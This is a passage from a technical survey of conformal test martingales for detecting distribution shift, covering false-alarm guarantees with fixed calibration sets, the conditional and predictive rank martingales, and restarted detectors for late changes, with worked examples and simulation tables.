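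With 2,040 scores, the same line hardly ever gives a false alarm for this reason, but Ville's proof fails just as badly. After 1,000 ordinary observations, a typical gambler has about $10^{-20}$ of the starting wealth. The expected wealth, averaged over both calibration sets and streams, is in the hundreds of millions, because a tiny fraction of calibration sets are biased enough to produce enormous gains. The proof needs an expected wealth of at most 1, so there is no general bound on false alarms, even where they are rare.

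Over a short run, a betting strategy has little time to learn from a reused calibration set. Cai and Koutsoukos's window detector multiplied at most 20 p-values at a time, so correlation between frames is a likelier cause of its false alarms than reuse of the calibration set. Leong's monitor for safety classifiers ran each martingale for at most 50 steps against 500 calibration scores. The straight-line betting strategy would gain only about 0.002 in log terms over such a run, so Leong's unproved assumption that reuse does no harm is reasonable for simple bets.

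Shaer and colleagues measured how often a gambler who learns raises false alarms. They computed randomised p-values from a fixed calibration set and adjusted a straight-line bet after every observation. All the data came from a standard normal distribution, so every alarm was false. They ran 100 streams for each of several calibration set sizes, with a threshold that should have kept the false-alarm rate at or below 5%. The rate exceeded 5% even for large calibration sets, and it was highest for small ones. This fits the calculation above, in which the time needed to profit from a biased mean is proportional to $n$.

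### Multiplying conformal e-values

Ranking discards information, since scores of 6.4 and 640 can get the same p-value. Bets can use the scores directly instead, through e-values. An e-value is a nonnegative number whose expected value is at most 1 under the null hypothesis, so a fair payoff is an e-value. One way to get a conformal e-value is to divide the new observation's score by the average score of all the observations so far, including the new one. If the observations are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to be any of them, so the expected result is 1.

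Each of these e-values is valid on its own, but Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman (2020), in *Conformal e-testing*, showed that their product can pass a threshold far more often than Ville's inequality would allow. Suppose every score is 0 or 1, a 1 has probability 0.001, and the e-value is 1 as long as all the scores are 0. The gambler's wealth then stays at 1 until the first 1 arrives. If the first 1 arrives at observation $n$, the average score is $1/n$, so the e-value is $n$ and the wealth jumps to $n$. The first 19 scores are all 0 with probability 98%, in which case the wealth is certain to reach 20 or more at some point. Ville's inequality would allow a probability of at most 5%. Making 1s rarer can bring the probability of passing any given threshold arbitrarily close to 100%.

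This failure comes from betting on the scores, not from reusing a fixed calibration set, since the average in the example runs over a growing set. After $n-1$ zeros in a row, the next e-value is $n$ with probability 0.001 and 1 otherwise, so its expected value is $1 + 0.001\,(n-1)$. The bet would be fair if the gambler knew the first $n$ scores but not their order, but it is favourable because the gambler knows the past scores. Conformal test martingales with a growing calibration set avoid the problem by betting only on p-values.

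Some weaker guarantees still hold. Vovk and colleagues proved that the product has an expected value of at most 1 at any time chosen in advance, so the chance that it is 20 or more at that time is at most 5%. In the example, the next 0 after the jump has an e-value of 0, which reduces the product to 0. The product is therefore rarely large at any given time, but a monitor that checks it after every observation will detect it whenever it is.

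They also proved that if CUSUM runs on conformal e-values with threshold $c$ and restarts after each alarm, false alarms make up at most $1/c$ of the observations in the long run.

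## Valid alarms from a fixed calibration set, 2026

A gambler who bets on ranks in a fixed calibration set can profit even when the data distribution has not shifted, by learning the set's accidental bias. Two methods from 2026 remove this profit while keeping the calibration set fixed. The first applies a penalty to every bet, large enough to cover the bias of most calibration sets. The second calculates the exact probability of each rank given the earlier ranks, and uses those probabilities to set the odds.

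### A penalty on every bet

Let $F(x)$ be the probability that an ordinary score is at most $x$. A monitor with access to $F$ would need no calibration set, because the values $F(X_t)$ are independent and uniform for ordinary scores $X_t$ when the scores are continuous. In practice the monitor has only the empirical version $\hat F(x)$, the fraction of the $n$ calibration scores that are at most $x$.

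The conditional conformal test martingale of Shaer and colleagues uses $\hat p_t = \hat F(X_t)$ as its p-value. The test is two-sided, and a high score gets a large p-value.

The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits how far $\hat F$ can stray from $F$. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the calibration set, the two curves differ by at most

$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

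at every point. For $n = 1{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$ the width $\epsilon$ is about 0.043. It is 0.30 for 20 calibration scores, and halving it always takes four times as many.

The gambler chooses a bet $\eta$ before each observation, positive to bet on large p-values and negative to bet on small ones. The payoff is

$$b(\hat p) = 1 + \kappa\bigl(\eta\,(\hat p - 0.5) - |\eta|\,\epsilon\bigr), \qquad \kappa = \frac{1}{0.5 + \epsilon}.$$

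Without the last term, this is the straight-line bet of the Simple Jumper. Liu and colleagues compare that term to a tax because the gambler pays it whatever the outcome. The factor $\kappa$ keeps the payoff between 0 and 2 for any $\eta$ between −1 and 1. With $n = 1{,}000$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\eta = 0.5$, a p-value of 0.9 multiplies the wealth by 1.33 and a p-value of 0.5 multiplies it by 0.96. The wealth stays the same at a p-value of 0.543.

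If the band holds for the calibration set, the bet is never favourable without a shift. The average of $F(X)$ over ordinary observations is 0.5, and $\hat F$ is always within $\epsilon$ of $F$, so the average p-value is within $\epsilon$ of 0.5. The expected gain from $\eta\,(\hat p - 0.5)$ is therefore at most $|\eta|\,\epsilon$, which the penalty cancels. So the wealth is a test supermartingale, and Ville's inequality limits the probability of a false alarm to $\alpha$ for that calibration set.

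This is a calibration-conditional guarantee, and it fails for at most a fraction $\delta$ of calibration sets. Averaged over all sets, the probability of false alarm is at most

$$\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\delta,$$

as Liu and colleagues state. With both numbers at 0.05 this comes to 9.75%.

The penalty is larger than a straight-line bet requires. The band covers the whole curve, but whether the bet is fair depends only on the average p-value. For $n = 1{,}000$, that average varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of 0.009, so a penalty of 0.018 would cover 95% of calibration sets. The wider band is useful for bets of other shapes.

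*Finite-Sample-Corrected Conformal Test Martingales for Wireless Link Adaptation*, in the *Proceedings of the Fifteenth Symposium on Conformal and Probabilistic Prediction with Applications* (2026), applies a similar correction to bets on whether a score crosses a threshold. Suppose the threshold should catch 10% of ordinary scores. With a band of width 0.043, it might catch as many as 14.3%, and a gambler betting on crossings would profit from the difference. The method computes the largest expected profit the band allows and subtracts it from the payoff. A simulated replay of a wireless link tests the method and shows how the corrected wealth can feed into alarms and retraining decisions.

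### Shifts that the penalty hides

Wealth grows after a shift only if the average p-value moves by more than the penalty. Shaer and colleagues call the excess the effective signal strength,

$$\Delta = \bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[\hat p] - 0.5\,\bigr| - \epsilon,$$

where the average is over post-shift observations with the calibration set held fixed. They proved that if every observation comes from the new distribution and $\Delta$ is positive, the alarm is certain to sound eventually. The expected wait is at most of the order of $\log(1/(\alpha\Delta))/\Delta^2$, plus a term of the order of $1/\Delta^2$. They know of no earlier guarantee of this kind for conformal test martingales. With a growing calibration set, contamination can prevent the alarm altogether.

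For weak shifts, though, the penalty can lengthen the wait more than contamination does. In the earlier example, a shift of 0.2 standard deviations moved the average p-value by 0.056, and contamination lengthened the wait from about 158 observations to 188. A penalty of 0.043 leaves an excess of only 0.013. Since the growth rate depends on the square of the excess, the wait becomes about 2,800 observations. With the smaller penalty of 0.018, it would be about 340.

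With 100 calibration scores, the penalty is 0.136, so a typical calibration set gives a negative $\Delta$ for this shift, and the theorem gives no guarantee.

### Learning how much to bet

The gambler does not know in advance which way the p-values will move, so Shaer and colleagues adjust $\eta$ with the online Newton step, a standard learning rule. After each observation, the rule moves $\eta$ in the direction that would have raised the last payoff. The steps get smaller as the squares of past adjustments add up. Because the slope of $|\eta|$ is undefined at zero, they replace $|\eta|$ with $\sqrt{\eta^2 + k^2}$ for a tiny $k$. They also keep $\eta$ between −0.5 and 0.5.

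After $T$ observations, the log wealth is at most $2\log(1+4T) + 0.5$ below that of the best fixed bet. For 1,000 observations this bound is about 17, while an alarm at a wealth of 20 requires a log wealth of only about 3. The bound is enough to prove that the alarm comes eventually, but it gives little information about the delay in a real deployment.

Without a shift, the learned bet fluctuates around zero, and every nonzero bet incurs the penalty. To slow the loss, Shaer and colleagues set any bet smaller than 0.1 to zero. They compared thresholds of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 and found that 0.1 gave the fastest detection, whether the shift was immediate or came after 200 observations. Liu and colleagues later replaced these settings with a restarting scheme.

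### The first experiments

Shaer and colleagues presented the method at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. In the simulations where a bet without the penalty had a false-alarm rate above 5%, the conditional martingale kept the rate below 5%. With 1,000 calibration scores, it detected rises in the mean of normal data sooner than a conformal martingale with a growing calibration set, whether the rise was immediate, delayed or gradual.

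In another simulated stream, values were correlated, each equal to 0.7 times the previous one plus fresh noise. The conditional martingale was again the fastest. A method that bets on pairs of observations was much slower, since it collects evidence half as often and has to estimate two parameters first. An alarm is correct in this experiment because the null hypothesis is independence. On ordinary camera footage, the same sensitivity to correlation would produce false alarms.

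They then used ImageNet-C, a collection of photographs with 15 kinds of artificial corruption, such as blur, noise and snow. The score was the entropy of an image classifier's output. The calibration set came from clean photographs, and each test stream contained up to 37,500 photographs with one kind of corruption at its highest severity.

The conditional martingale was faster than the growing-set one when it had at least 500 calibration scores, but not when it had only 100. For digital corruptions, such as heavy image compression, it missed the shift in 9 of 150 streams, while the growing-set martingale missed it in 4. Shaer and colleagues recommend a calibration set of about 500 and suggest that synthetic data might help when fewer real scores are available.

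### Exact odds for the next rank

The predictive rank martingale of Kuang and Xia needs no penalty. The urn law gives the null probability of each rank, $\pi_{t,j} = (1 + N_{t-1,j})/(n+t)$, where $N_{t-1,j}$ counts its earlier occurrences in the stream. The gambler forecasts the next rank by assigning a probability $q_{t,j}$ to each of the $n+1$ possibilities. When the observation arrives with rank $R_t$, the wealth is multiplied by the forecast probability of that rank divided by its null probability:

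$$M_t = M_{t-1}\cdot\frac{q_{t,R_t}}{\pi_{t,R_t}}.$$

The expected payoff without a shift is

$$\sum_j \pi_{t,j}\cdot\frac{q_{t,j}}{\pi_{t,j}} = \sum_j q_{t,j} = 1,$$

so the wealth is a test martingale whatever forecasts the gambler makes, provided that they depend only on earlier ranks. The probability of false alarm is at most $\alpha$ for any size of calibration set. This is a marginal guarantee.

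Forecasting every rank separately would be unwieldy, so Kuang and Xia let the gambler bet on a single feature of the rank. They number the ranks from the bottom, so that rank $n+1$ means higher than every calibration score. The position $u = (R_t - 1)/n$ is then the fraction of calibration scores below the new one. A feature is a function $h(u)$, chosen before seeing any data, whose values span a range of at most 1. The procedure is:

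1. Start with a wealth of 1, a bet $\lambda_1 = 0$ and a count of zero for each rank.
2. Before each observation, compute the null probabilities $\pi_{t,j}$ and the average value of the feature under them.
3. Rank the observation against the fixed calibration set. Let $Z_t$ be the value of the feature minus the average from step 2.
4. Multiply the wealth by $1 + \lambda_t Z_t$, and sound the alarm if it has reached $1/\alpha$.
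5. Add 1 to the count for the rank that occurred, and update the bet by the online Newton step:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \frac{4.5\,g_t}{1 + g_1^2 + \dots + g_t^2}, \qquad g_t = \frac{Z_t}{1 + \lambda_t Z_t}.$$

A cap on the size of $\lambda_{t+1}$, which is always between 0.75 and 1, keeps every payoff at 0.25 or more.

The bet is fair because $Z_t$ has mean zero when there is no shift. It corresponds to the forecast $q_{t,j} = \pi_{t,j}(1 + \lambda_t Z_t)$, where $Z_t$ is computed as if the observed rank were $j$.

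### A small worked update

Suppose there are four calibration scores, so a new score can have one of five ranks. The gambler uses the feature $h(u) = u - 0.5$, which takes the values −0.5, −0.25, 0, 0.25 and 0.5. The first four live observations score higher than every calibration score.

| Observation | Null probability of the top rank | Average feature under the null | $Z_t$ | Bet $\lambda_t$ | Wealth |
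|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2/6 | 0.083 | 0.417 | 1 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 3/7 | 0.143 | 0.357 | 1 | 1.92 |
| 4 | 4/8 | 0.188 | 0.313 | 1 | 2.52 |

The gambler places no bet on the first observation, which gives $g_1 = 0.5$. The update would move the bet to $4.5 \times 0.5/1.25 = 1.8$, but the cap reduces it to 1. For the second observation, this bet amounts to a forecast of 47% for the top rank, compared with its null probability of 33%. The payoff is the ratio of these two probabilities, 1.42.

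Each repeat of the top rank multiplies the wealth by a smaller factor than the one before, because each repeat makes it more plausible that the four calibration scores are all low by chance. If the observations kept landing above all four scores, the wealth would pass 20 at the nineteenth observation. If the payouts instead treated all five ranks as always equally likely, the factor would be 1.5 each time and the wealth would pass 20 at the ninth.

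### Direction and spread

The feature $u - 0.5$, which Kuang and Xia call the order feature, detects scores that move up or down. Like the Simple Jumper, it can miss a change in spread. For example, if the standard deviation of normal scores rises from 1 to 1.5, the average position is still 0.5.

For such changes they use the dispersion feature,

$$h(u) = |2u - 1| - 0.5,$$

which is high at both ends of the range and low in the middle. When the standard deviation of normal scores changes from 1 to $\sigma$, the average of this feature moves from 0 to

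$$\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan(\sigma) - 0.5,$$

or about 0.126 for $\sigma = 1.5$. The quadratic bet that Hallberg Szabadváry proposed for the same problem has a similar shape.

A monitor can use both features by giving each half of the starting wealth and adding up the results. The total is also a test martingale, and its log wealth is never more than $\log 2$, or about 0.69, below that of the better feature.

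Kuang and Xia tested three shifts with no signal in the order feature. One raised the standard deviation from 1 to 1.5. The other two gave the distribution heavier tails without changing its mean or variance. After 1,000 observations, the dispersion feature and the portfolio had detected nearly all of these shifts, while the order feature, the conditional martingale and a growing-set martingale had detected almost none.

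They also proved that the alarm is increasingly certain to sound as the calibration set grows, provided the feature's average after the shift, $\Delta_h$, is not zero. For a fixed chance that the alarm sounds, the number of observations needed is at most of the order of $\log(1/(\alpha|\Delta_h|))/\Delta_h^2$. The constant in the proof is at least 2,048, so the theorem describes how the delay depends on the size of the shift but does not predict the delay itself.

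### How the methods compare

Kuang and Xia reran Shaer and colleagues' nine normal-data settings, with 1,000 calibration scores, a threshold of 20 and 1,000 repetitions. They took the conditional martingale from the code released by Shaer and colleagues. The table shows how many observations after the shift each method needed to detect it in 80% of runs.

| Change in the mean | Order feature | Portfolio | Conditional martingale | Growing calibration set |
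|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises by 1 at once | 24 | 27 | 30 | 37 |
| Rises by 1.5 at once | 15 | 17 | 17 | 24 |
| Rises by 2 at once | 11 | 12 | 13 | 19 |
| Rises by 2 at observation 200 | 27 | 27 | 34 | 38 |
| Rises by 2 at observation 600 | 43 | 42 | 55 | 61 |
| Rises by 2 at observation 4,000 | 113 | 111 | 147 | 167 |
| Rises by 0.015 per observation | 68 | 71 | 77 | 76 |
| Rises by 0.03 per observation | 44 | 46 | 49 | 52 |
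| Rises by 0.05 per observation | 33 | 35 | 37 | 40 |

The order feature needed between 10% and 23% fewer observations than the conditional martingale in every setting.

The growing-set martingale probably came last in the third row because its bets were smaller. Contamination cannot explain the result, since fewer than 20 of the martingale's more than 1,000 scores came from after the shift by the time of its alarm. The version that Kuang and Xia ran had payoffs between 0.75 and 1.25, while the order feature's could range from about 0.5 to 1.5. With maximum bets in the right direction from the start, the growing-set martingale would have needed about 16 observations to raise an alarm, the conditional one 10 and the order feature 9. The measured figures are each two or three observations higher, which is roughly the time it takes to learn the bet. The same limit may also have contributed to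 the lead that Shaer and colleagues reported for their method over the growing-set martingale.

The differences were much larger with few calibration scores. Kuang and Xia again used a classifier's entropy as the score, this time on CIFAR-10-C, a set of small pictures with the same kinds of corruption as ImageNet-C. For each size of calibration set, they ran 150 streams of 5,000 corrupted pictures each, covering all 15 corruptions at their highest severity. The table again gives the number of observations needed for 80% detection.

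| Calibration pictures | Order feature | Portfolio | Growing calibration set | Conditional martingale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28 | 40 | 176 | Not reached in 5,000 |
| 30 | 23 | 28 | 61 | 3,757 |
| 50 | 20 | 26 | 40 | 94 |

The conditional martingale's result was predictable from its penalty. With 20 calibration scores and $\delta = 0.05$, the average p-value has to rise from 0.5 to above 0.80 before the wealth can grow steadily. Kuang and Xia tested it with far fewer than the 500 calibration scores its developers recommend. The comparison shows which method to choose when calibration data are scarce, though the developers of the winning method ran it, and only on streams of unrelated pictures.

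### A growing calibration set in disguise

The predictive rank martingale does not escape the dilution of evidence entirely. After a shift, new scores keep landing in the same few ranks, and the null probabilities of those ranks rise with every repeat. By Kuang and Xia's calculation, the average of $Z_t$ at observation $t$ after an immediate shift is proportional to

$$\frac{n+1}{n+t}.$$

With 20 calibration scores, the average payoff falls by more than half by observation 28. Contamination reduces the signal in a growing calibration set by almost the same factor.

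The predictive rank martingale is a conformal test martingale with a growing calibration set and a particular betting function. A gambler who sees the ranks in the growing set can reconstruct the order of all the scores so far, and so can tell which of the $n+t$ gaps between them belong to each rank in the original calibration set. By the counting argument behind the urn law, the next score is equally likely to fall in any of these gaps. A bet that multiplies the gambler's wealth by $q_{t,j}/\pi_{t,j}$ when the score falls in a gap of rank $j$ is therefore fair, and it produces exactly the same wealth as the predictive rank martingale. The method's guarantee thus needs only exchangeability, although Kuang and Xia assume independence.

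Keeping the calibration set fixed reduces noise. If the set grows, post-shift scores gradually fill it, their p-values spread out between 0 and 1, and a linear bet on them wins and loses almost at random. When the same scores are ranked against the original set, their ranks stay concentrated at one end.

### What no monitor can detect

A monitor with a small calibration set can miss a shift even if it runs forever. Suppose ordinary scores are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the live scores have mean $\mu$ from the first observation. With an endless stream, the monitor could eventually estimate the live distribution exactly, but it can estimate the ordinary distribution only from the $n$ calibration scores.

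The monitor therefore has to decide whether the calibration scores could have come from the live distribution too. If they did, there was no shift, and the chance of an alarm may be at most $\alpha$. No monitor can do better than the best statistical test of $n$ observations at that error rate. Kuang and Xia show that for normal scores this limits the chance of ever detecting the shift to

$$\Phi\bigl(\sqrt{n}\,|\mu| - \Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)\bigr),$$

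where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. For 20 calibration scores, a shift of 0.5 and $\alpha = 0.05$, this is

$$\Phi(2.236 - 1.645) = \Phi(0.591) \approx 0.72.$$

So at least 28% of such shifts go undetected, however long the monitor runs. The maximum detection rate is 47% with 10 calibration scores, 97% with 50 and more than 99.9% with 100. Ordinary observations that arrive before the shift also count as calibration scores, so after 80 of them a calibration set of 20 has the same maximum as one of 100.

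The bound applies to every method that keeps the probability of false alarm at or below $\alpha$ for all distributions, including methods whose calibration sets grow. It is consistent with the theorem that the conditional martingale is certain to raise an alarm, because that theorem covers only calibration sets with a positive $\Delta$. A shift of 0.5 moves the average p-value by 0.138, but the penalty with 20 calibration scores is 0.30, so a typical set of that size does not have a positive $\Delta$. It takes about 97 scores to bring the penalty below 0.138.

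A stricter guarantee would limit detection. Kuang and Xia proved that if a monitor's probability of false alarm is at most $\alpha$ for every calibration set and every distribution of ordinary scores, its probability of detecting any shift is also at most $\alpha$.

To see why, suppose a calibration set of fine-weather frames is followed by a stream of heavy rain. Suppose also that ordinary driving is nearly always in heavy rain, but one frame in a million is one of these exact fine-weather frames. The same calibration set could then arise by coincidence, and the rain that follows would be ordinary, so the monitor may sound an alarm with probability at most $\alpha$. As the fine-weather frames become ever rarer, the stream becomes indistinguishable from pure rain, and the bound of $\alpha$ still applies.

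Both methods avoid this result by allowing for unlucky calibration sets. The conditional martingale has no guarantee for a fraction $\delta$ of calibration sets, and the predictive rank martingale only limits the false-alarm probability averaged over all of them.

### A dispute over the conditional guarantee

Kuang and Xia object that the conditional guarantee does not limit the overall probability of a false alarm to $\alpha$. Shaer and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.1$ in their simulations, which gives an overall bound of 14.5%. With $\delta = 0.1$, no alarm threshold can bring that bound down to 5%.

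They also constructed a case in which the true rate exceeds $\alpha$. With five calibration scores, $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.9$, the probability of a false alarm on an endless stream is at least 1.22%. The conditional guarantee still holds in this case, but nobody would choose $\delta = 0.9$ in practice because it allows the band to fail for nine calibration sets in ten.

For continuous scores and realistic settings, the objection matters little in practice. A straight-line bet becomes favourable only if the average p-value for the calibration set is off by more than the penalty. With 1,000 calibration scores and $\delta = 0.1$, that would require an error of 4.2 standard deviations, which occurs in about one calibration set in 45,000. The overall probability of false alarm is therefore at most about 5.002%, far below the general bound. This is consistent with Kuang and Xia's simulations,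 which used 10,000 streams of 20,000 ordinary observations for each size of calibration set. Neither the conditional martingale nor any other method they tested had a false-alarm rate above 5%.

A designer can also get a proven overall limit of 5% by setting $\delta = 0.025$ and raising the alarm threshold from 20 to 39. With 1,000 calibration scores, this increases the penalty only from 0.039 to 0.047.

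The objection about ties is more serious. Shaer and colleagues state that their guarantee holds for any distribution, but the proof relies on $F(X)$ averaging 0.5, which is true only for continuous scores. Kuang and Xia tried scores that are 0 or 1 with equal probability. Scores of 0 and 1 get p-values of about 0.5 and 1, so the average p-value is 0.75 without any shift. The conditional martingale raised a false alarm in all 5,000 simulated streams, each only 200 observations long. The order feature, which breaks ties at random, raised one in 3.4% of them.

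Breaking ties at random would also repair the conditional martingale. Ties matter for coarse scores such as ratings. If five ratings are equally common, the average p-value is 0.6 instead of 0.5, and the penalty for a calibration set of 1,000 is far too small to cover the difference. The entropy of a classifier's output seldom produces ties.

Unlike a calibration-conditional guarantee, a marginal one limits only the average false-alarm rate across calibration sets. A marginal limit of 5% would allow one set in twenty to raise a false alarm every time, as long as the others never did.

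Raising the threshold converts a marginal guarantee into a conditional one. With a threshold of 200, the predictive rank martingale has a false-alarm probability of at most 0.5%, averaged over calibration sets. At most a tenth of calibration sets can then have a false-alarm probability above 5%, since otherwise the average would exceed 0.5%. The conditional martingale gives the same guarantee with $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.1$. The drawback of raising the threshold is that the gambler's wealth must grow ten times larger before an alarm than it would for a marginal 5% guarantee, which needs a threshold of only 20.

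## Shifts that come after a long quiet period, 2026

In Kuang and Xia's simulations, every method took roughly ten times as long to detect a rise in the mean at observation 4,000 as a rise at the start. Two papers from autumn 2026 show how to make the detection delay grow only with the logarithm of the quiet period's length, while still limiting the probability of ever raising a false alarm.

### What a quiet period costs

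In the earlier rain example, the power bet with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ lost an average of 0.193 in log wealth per ordinary observation and gained 0.307 per rainy observation. Suppose the rain begins after 10,000 ordinary observations and the alarm sounds at a wealth of 20, which corresponds to $\alpha = 0.05$. When the rain begins, log wealth is typically about −1,931, and it has to reach 3.0, which takes $1{,}934/0.307$, or about 6,300 observations. The delay is proportional to the quiet period, at 0.63 rainy observations for each ordinary one.

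This calculation assumes ample calibration data and no contamination, so the p-values keep the same distribution throughout the rain. If the calibration set held only the 10,000 ordinary scores when the rain began and then grew by adding rainy ones, the gambler would typically never recover. The average gain would fall to zero after about 6,800 rainy observations, when the gambler would have won back only a third of the loss.

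Averaging over $\varepsilon$, as in the simple mixture, reduces the delay. The accounts with $\varepsilon$ close to 1 lose very little in the quiet period, but they grow slowly in the rain. After $T$ ordinary observations and $r$ rainy ones, the log wealth of the best account is about $r^2/(2(T+r))$, so $r$ must be of order $\sqrt{T}$ before the alarm can sound. For $T = 10{,}000$, the mixture needs roughly 380 rainy observations to raise the alarm.

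### A share of the wealth for every start time

The remedy in the paper by Bhattacharyya and Ramdas is to start a new gambler at every time $k$, with a share $w_k$ of the initial wealth. The shares add up to 1. Each gambler holds cash until time $k$ and then starts betting, so the one who starts just after the change has lost nothing. With a single betting function $g$, the total wealth is

$$\sum_{k \le t} w_k \prod_{j=k}^{t} g(p_j) \;+\; \sum_{k > t} w_k.$$

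Every account is a fair game and no new money enters, so the total is a test martingale and Ville's inequality applies. In the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic, by contrast, each new gambler brings a whole unit, and only the average run length has a bound. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas cover both cases with one theorem. If the alarm sounds when the first sum reaches $b$, the probability of false alarm is at most the total weight divided by $b$, and the average run length is at least $b$ divided by the largest weight.

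The first sum, $S_t$, is cheap to compute for a single betting function, because $S_t = (S_{t-1} + w_t)\,g(p_t)$.

If $w_k$ is proportional to $k^{-1.1}$, the weights add up to 1 after division by 10.58, and the gambler who starts at observation 10,001 gets about 3.8 millionths of the initial wealth. This gambler's log wealth has to grow by 12.5 to make up for the small share and by another 3.0 to bring the total to the threshold of 20. At 0.307 per observation, that takes about 50 observations instead of 6,300. Over so short a time, contamination of a growing calibration set with 10,000 scores adds only one or two observations. If the rain came after a million ordinary observations, the restarted test would need about 67 and the unrestarted one about 630,000.

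The cost of restarting is $\log(1/w_k)$, so the weights should fall as slowly as possible. They cannot be proportional to $1/k$, whose sum is infinite. By default, Bhattacharyya and Ramdas use

$$w_k = \frac{1}{\log(e+k-1)} - \frac{1}{\log(e+k)},$$

which is close to $1/(k \log^2 k)$ and costs about $\log k + 2\log\log k$. These weights give the best constant in their theorems, but for late changes they become cheaper than $k^{-1.1}$ only after about $10^{25}$ observations. In the rain example they raise the delay from 50 to 54.

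### How slow the older detectors can be

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas proved that an ordinary conformal test martingale can be slow to detect a change even with the ideal bet. In their example, the observations are uniform between 0 and 1 before the change and have a density proportional to $e^x$ afterwards, and the gambler uses that density as the betting function. Log wealth falls by an average of 0.041 per observation before the change, and a single bet can raise it by at most 0.459. Even if every bet after the change gained the maximum, recovery would take 9% of the length of the quiet period. At the actual average gain, it would take about as long as the quiet period, and contamination slows it further.

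The conformal CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts statistics let a new gambler enter at every observation, but they can still be slow after a long quiet period because each newcomer copies the bets of the original gambler. Suppose the original gambler divides the starting wealth between two accounts, one betting on large p-values and the other, more cautiously, on small ones. The cautious account loses less in the quiet period and ends up with nearly all the money. If a change at time $T$ then makes the p-values large, every newcomer starts by betting mostly on small ones, and the account betting on large p-values needs a time proportional to $T$ to catch up. When $T$ is the square root of the required average run length $\gamma$, the delay is therefore at least of the order of $\sqrt{\gamma}$. The restarted version avoids this by dividing each newcomer's wealth afresh between the accounts.

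Another example has the same $\sqrt{\gamma}$ delay with only one betting function, but it is weaker evidence against the older statistics. The shift leaves the mean p-value at 0.5, and the betting function is linear, so it cannot gain from such a shift and restarting would not help. With a single fixed betting function, the older statistics already restart properly, and any slowness comes from the choice of function.

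### Learning the score from earlier ranks

A gambler who restarts still needs a bet that suits the shift. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas let the monitor learn one by relabelling the ranks:

1. Cut the stream into short blocks whose lengths are fixed in advance.
2. At the end of each block, fit a histogram to its p-values.
3. During the next block, rearrange the possible ranks so that those where the histogram was highest come last.
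4. Bet that the rearranged p-values cluster near 1, using a mixture of increasing betting functions from a fixed list.

For example, if unusual observations had p-values near both 0 and 1, the rearrangement would move both groups to the same end. False alarms stay under control because equally likely ranks remain equally likely in any order chosen beforehand.

The order, like a betting function, may depend only on earlier ranks, not on the observations themselves. Otherwise a monitor could use a score that is 0 for every value already seen and 1 for any other. With continuous data, each new observation would then get the highest score, even if nothing had changed.

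Let $D$ be the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the post-change distribution from the pre-change one. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas proved that, as $T$ grows, the delay of the learned method is at most about

$$\frac{\log T}{D}$$

when the monitor limits the probability of false alarm, and $\log\gamma / D$ when it requires an average run length of $\gamma$. They also proved that no valid detector can do better to first order over a range of late change times. The second result compares only detectors whose chance of a false alarm within $m$ observations is at most $m/\gamma$, since a detector could otherwise look fast by sounding often before the change.

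These rates require a base score from which the likelihood ratio can be recovered. Any other score discards information and replaces $D$ with the smaller divergence between the two score distributions.

The formulas are a poor guide to actual delays. In the rain example, the formula gives $\log 10{,}000/0.307$, or 30 observations, compared with 50 in the fuller calculation, because it leaves out the alarm threshold and part of the delay that the weights add. The learning step is even less practical. At observation $t$, the number of histogram bins is $(\log t)^{1/8}$ rounded down to a power of two. This stays at 1 until about observation $10^{111}$, and with one bin the rearrangement changes nothing. A designer could use more bins without losing control of false alarms, but the proof of optimality would not cover that choice.

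### A 350-fold shorter delay

The simulations by Bhattacharyya and Ramdas used fixed scores, so they tested the restarts but not the learning. The data were normal with variance 1, and the mean rose from 0 to 1.2 at the change time $T$. Both detectors used the power bet with $\varepsilon = 0.15$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, and the restart weights were proportional to $k^{-1.1}$. The simulations ran 50 streams for each $T$ and ended each one $5T$ observations after the change.

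| Ordinary observations before the change | Changes found by the restarted test | Median delay, restarted | Changes found by the unrestarted test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 28% | Over 1,250 | 0% |
| 500 | 68% | 37.5 | 0% |
| 1,000 | 86% | 37 | 0% |
| 1,500 | 94% | 38.5 | 0% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 34.5 | 0% |

At the latest change time plotted, restarting shortened the median delay about 350-fold. That figure depends on where the simulation stopped, because the unrestarted test found none of the changes in the table and its delay was recorded as the limit of $5T$. The bet put the unrestarted test at a further disadvantage, since $\varepsilon = 0.15$ loses 1.05 in log wealth per ordinary observation, more than five times as much as $\varepsilon = 0.5$.

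Contamination probably causes the misses in the first rows. After only 250 ordinary observations, a few dozen shifted scores make up a noticeable part of the growing calibration set, and restarting does not fix this.

### Why the change time has to grow

The theorems let $T$ grow without limit because detection cannot be guaranteed when $T$ stays fixed and only the stream after the change gets longer. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas proved that, for any detector with a false alarm probability of at most $\alpha$ and any pre-change distribution, there are changes that the detector catches with probability at most $\alpha$, or arbitrarily close to it.

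Suppose only ten ordinary observations come before the change, and the new distribution is a mixture of 99% the old one and 1% something else. Compare this stream with one that follows the new distribution from the start, in which nothing changes. The two streams differ only in their first ten observations, which can change the probability of an alarm by at most 10 percentage points. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the detector therefore finds the change with probability at most 15%, however long it runs. A fraction smaller than 1% lowers this limit towards 5%. Kuang and Xia's limit for small calibration sets rests on the same argument.

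### Restarts with a fixed calibration set

A monitor with a fixed calibration set avoids contamination but may need a penalty on every bet, as in the conditional martingale of Shaer and colleagues. Liu and colleagues proved that if this penalty exceeds the bias of the calibration set, the expected delay of any constant bet grows in proportion to the quiet period. With 1,000 calibration scores and $\delta = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.039. A rise of one standard deviation in the scores moves the average p-value by 0.260, which leaves 0.221 after the penalty. If the calibration set has no bias, a constant bet needs at least 660 observations on average to detect such a rise after 4,000 ordinary ones.

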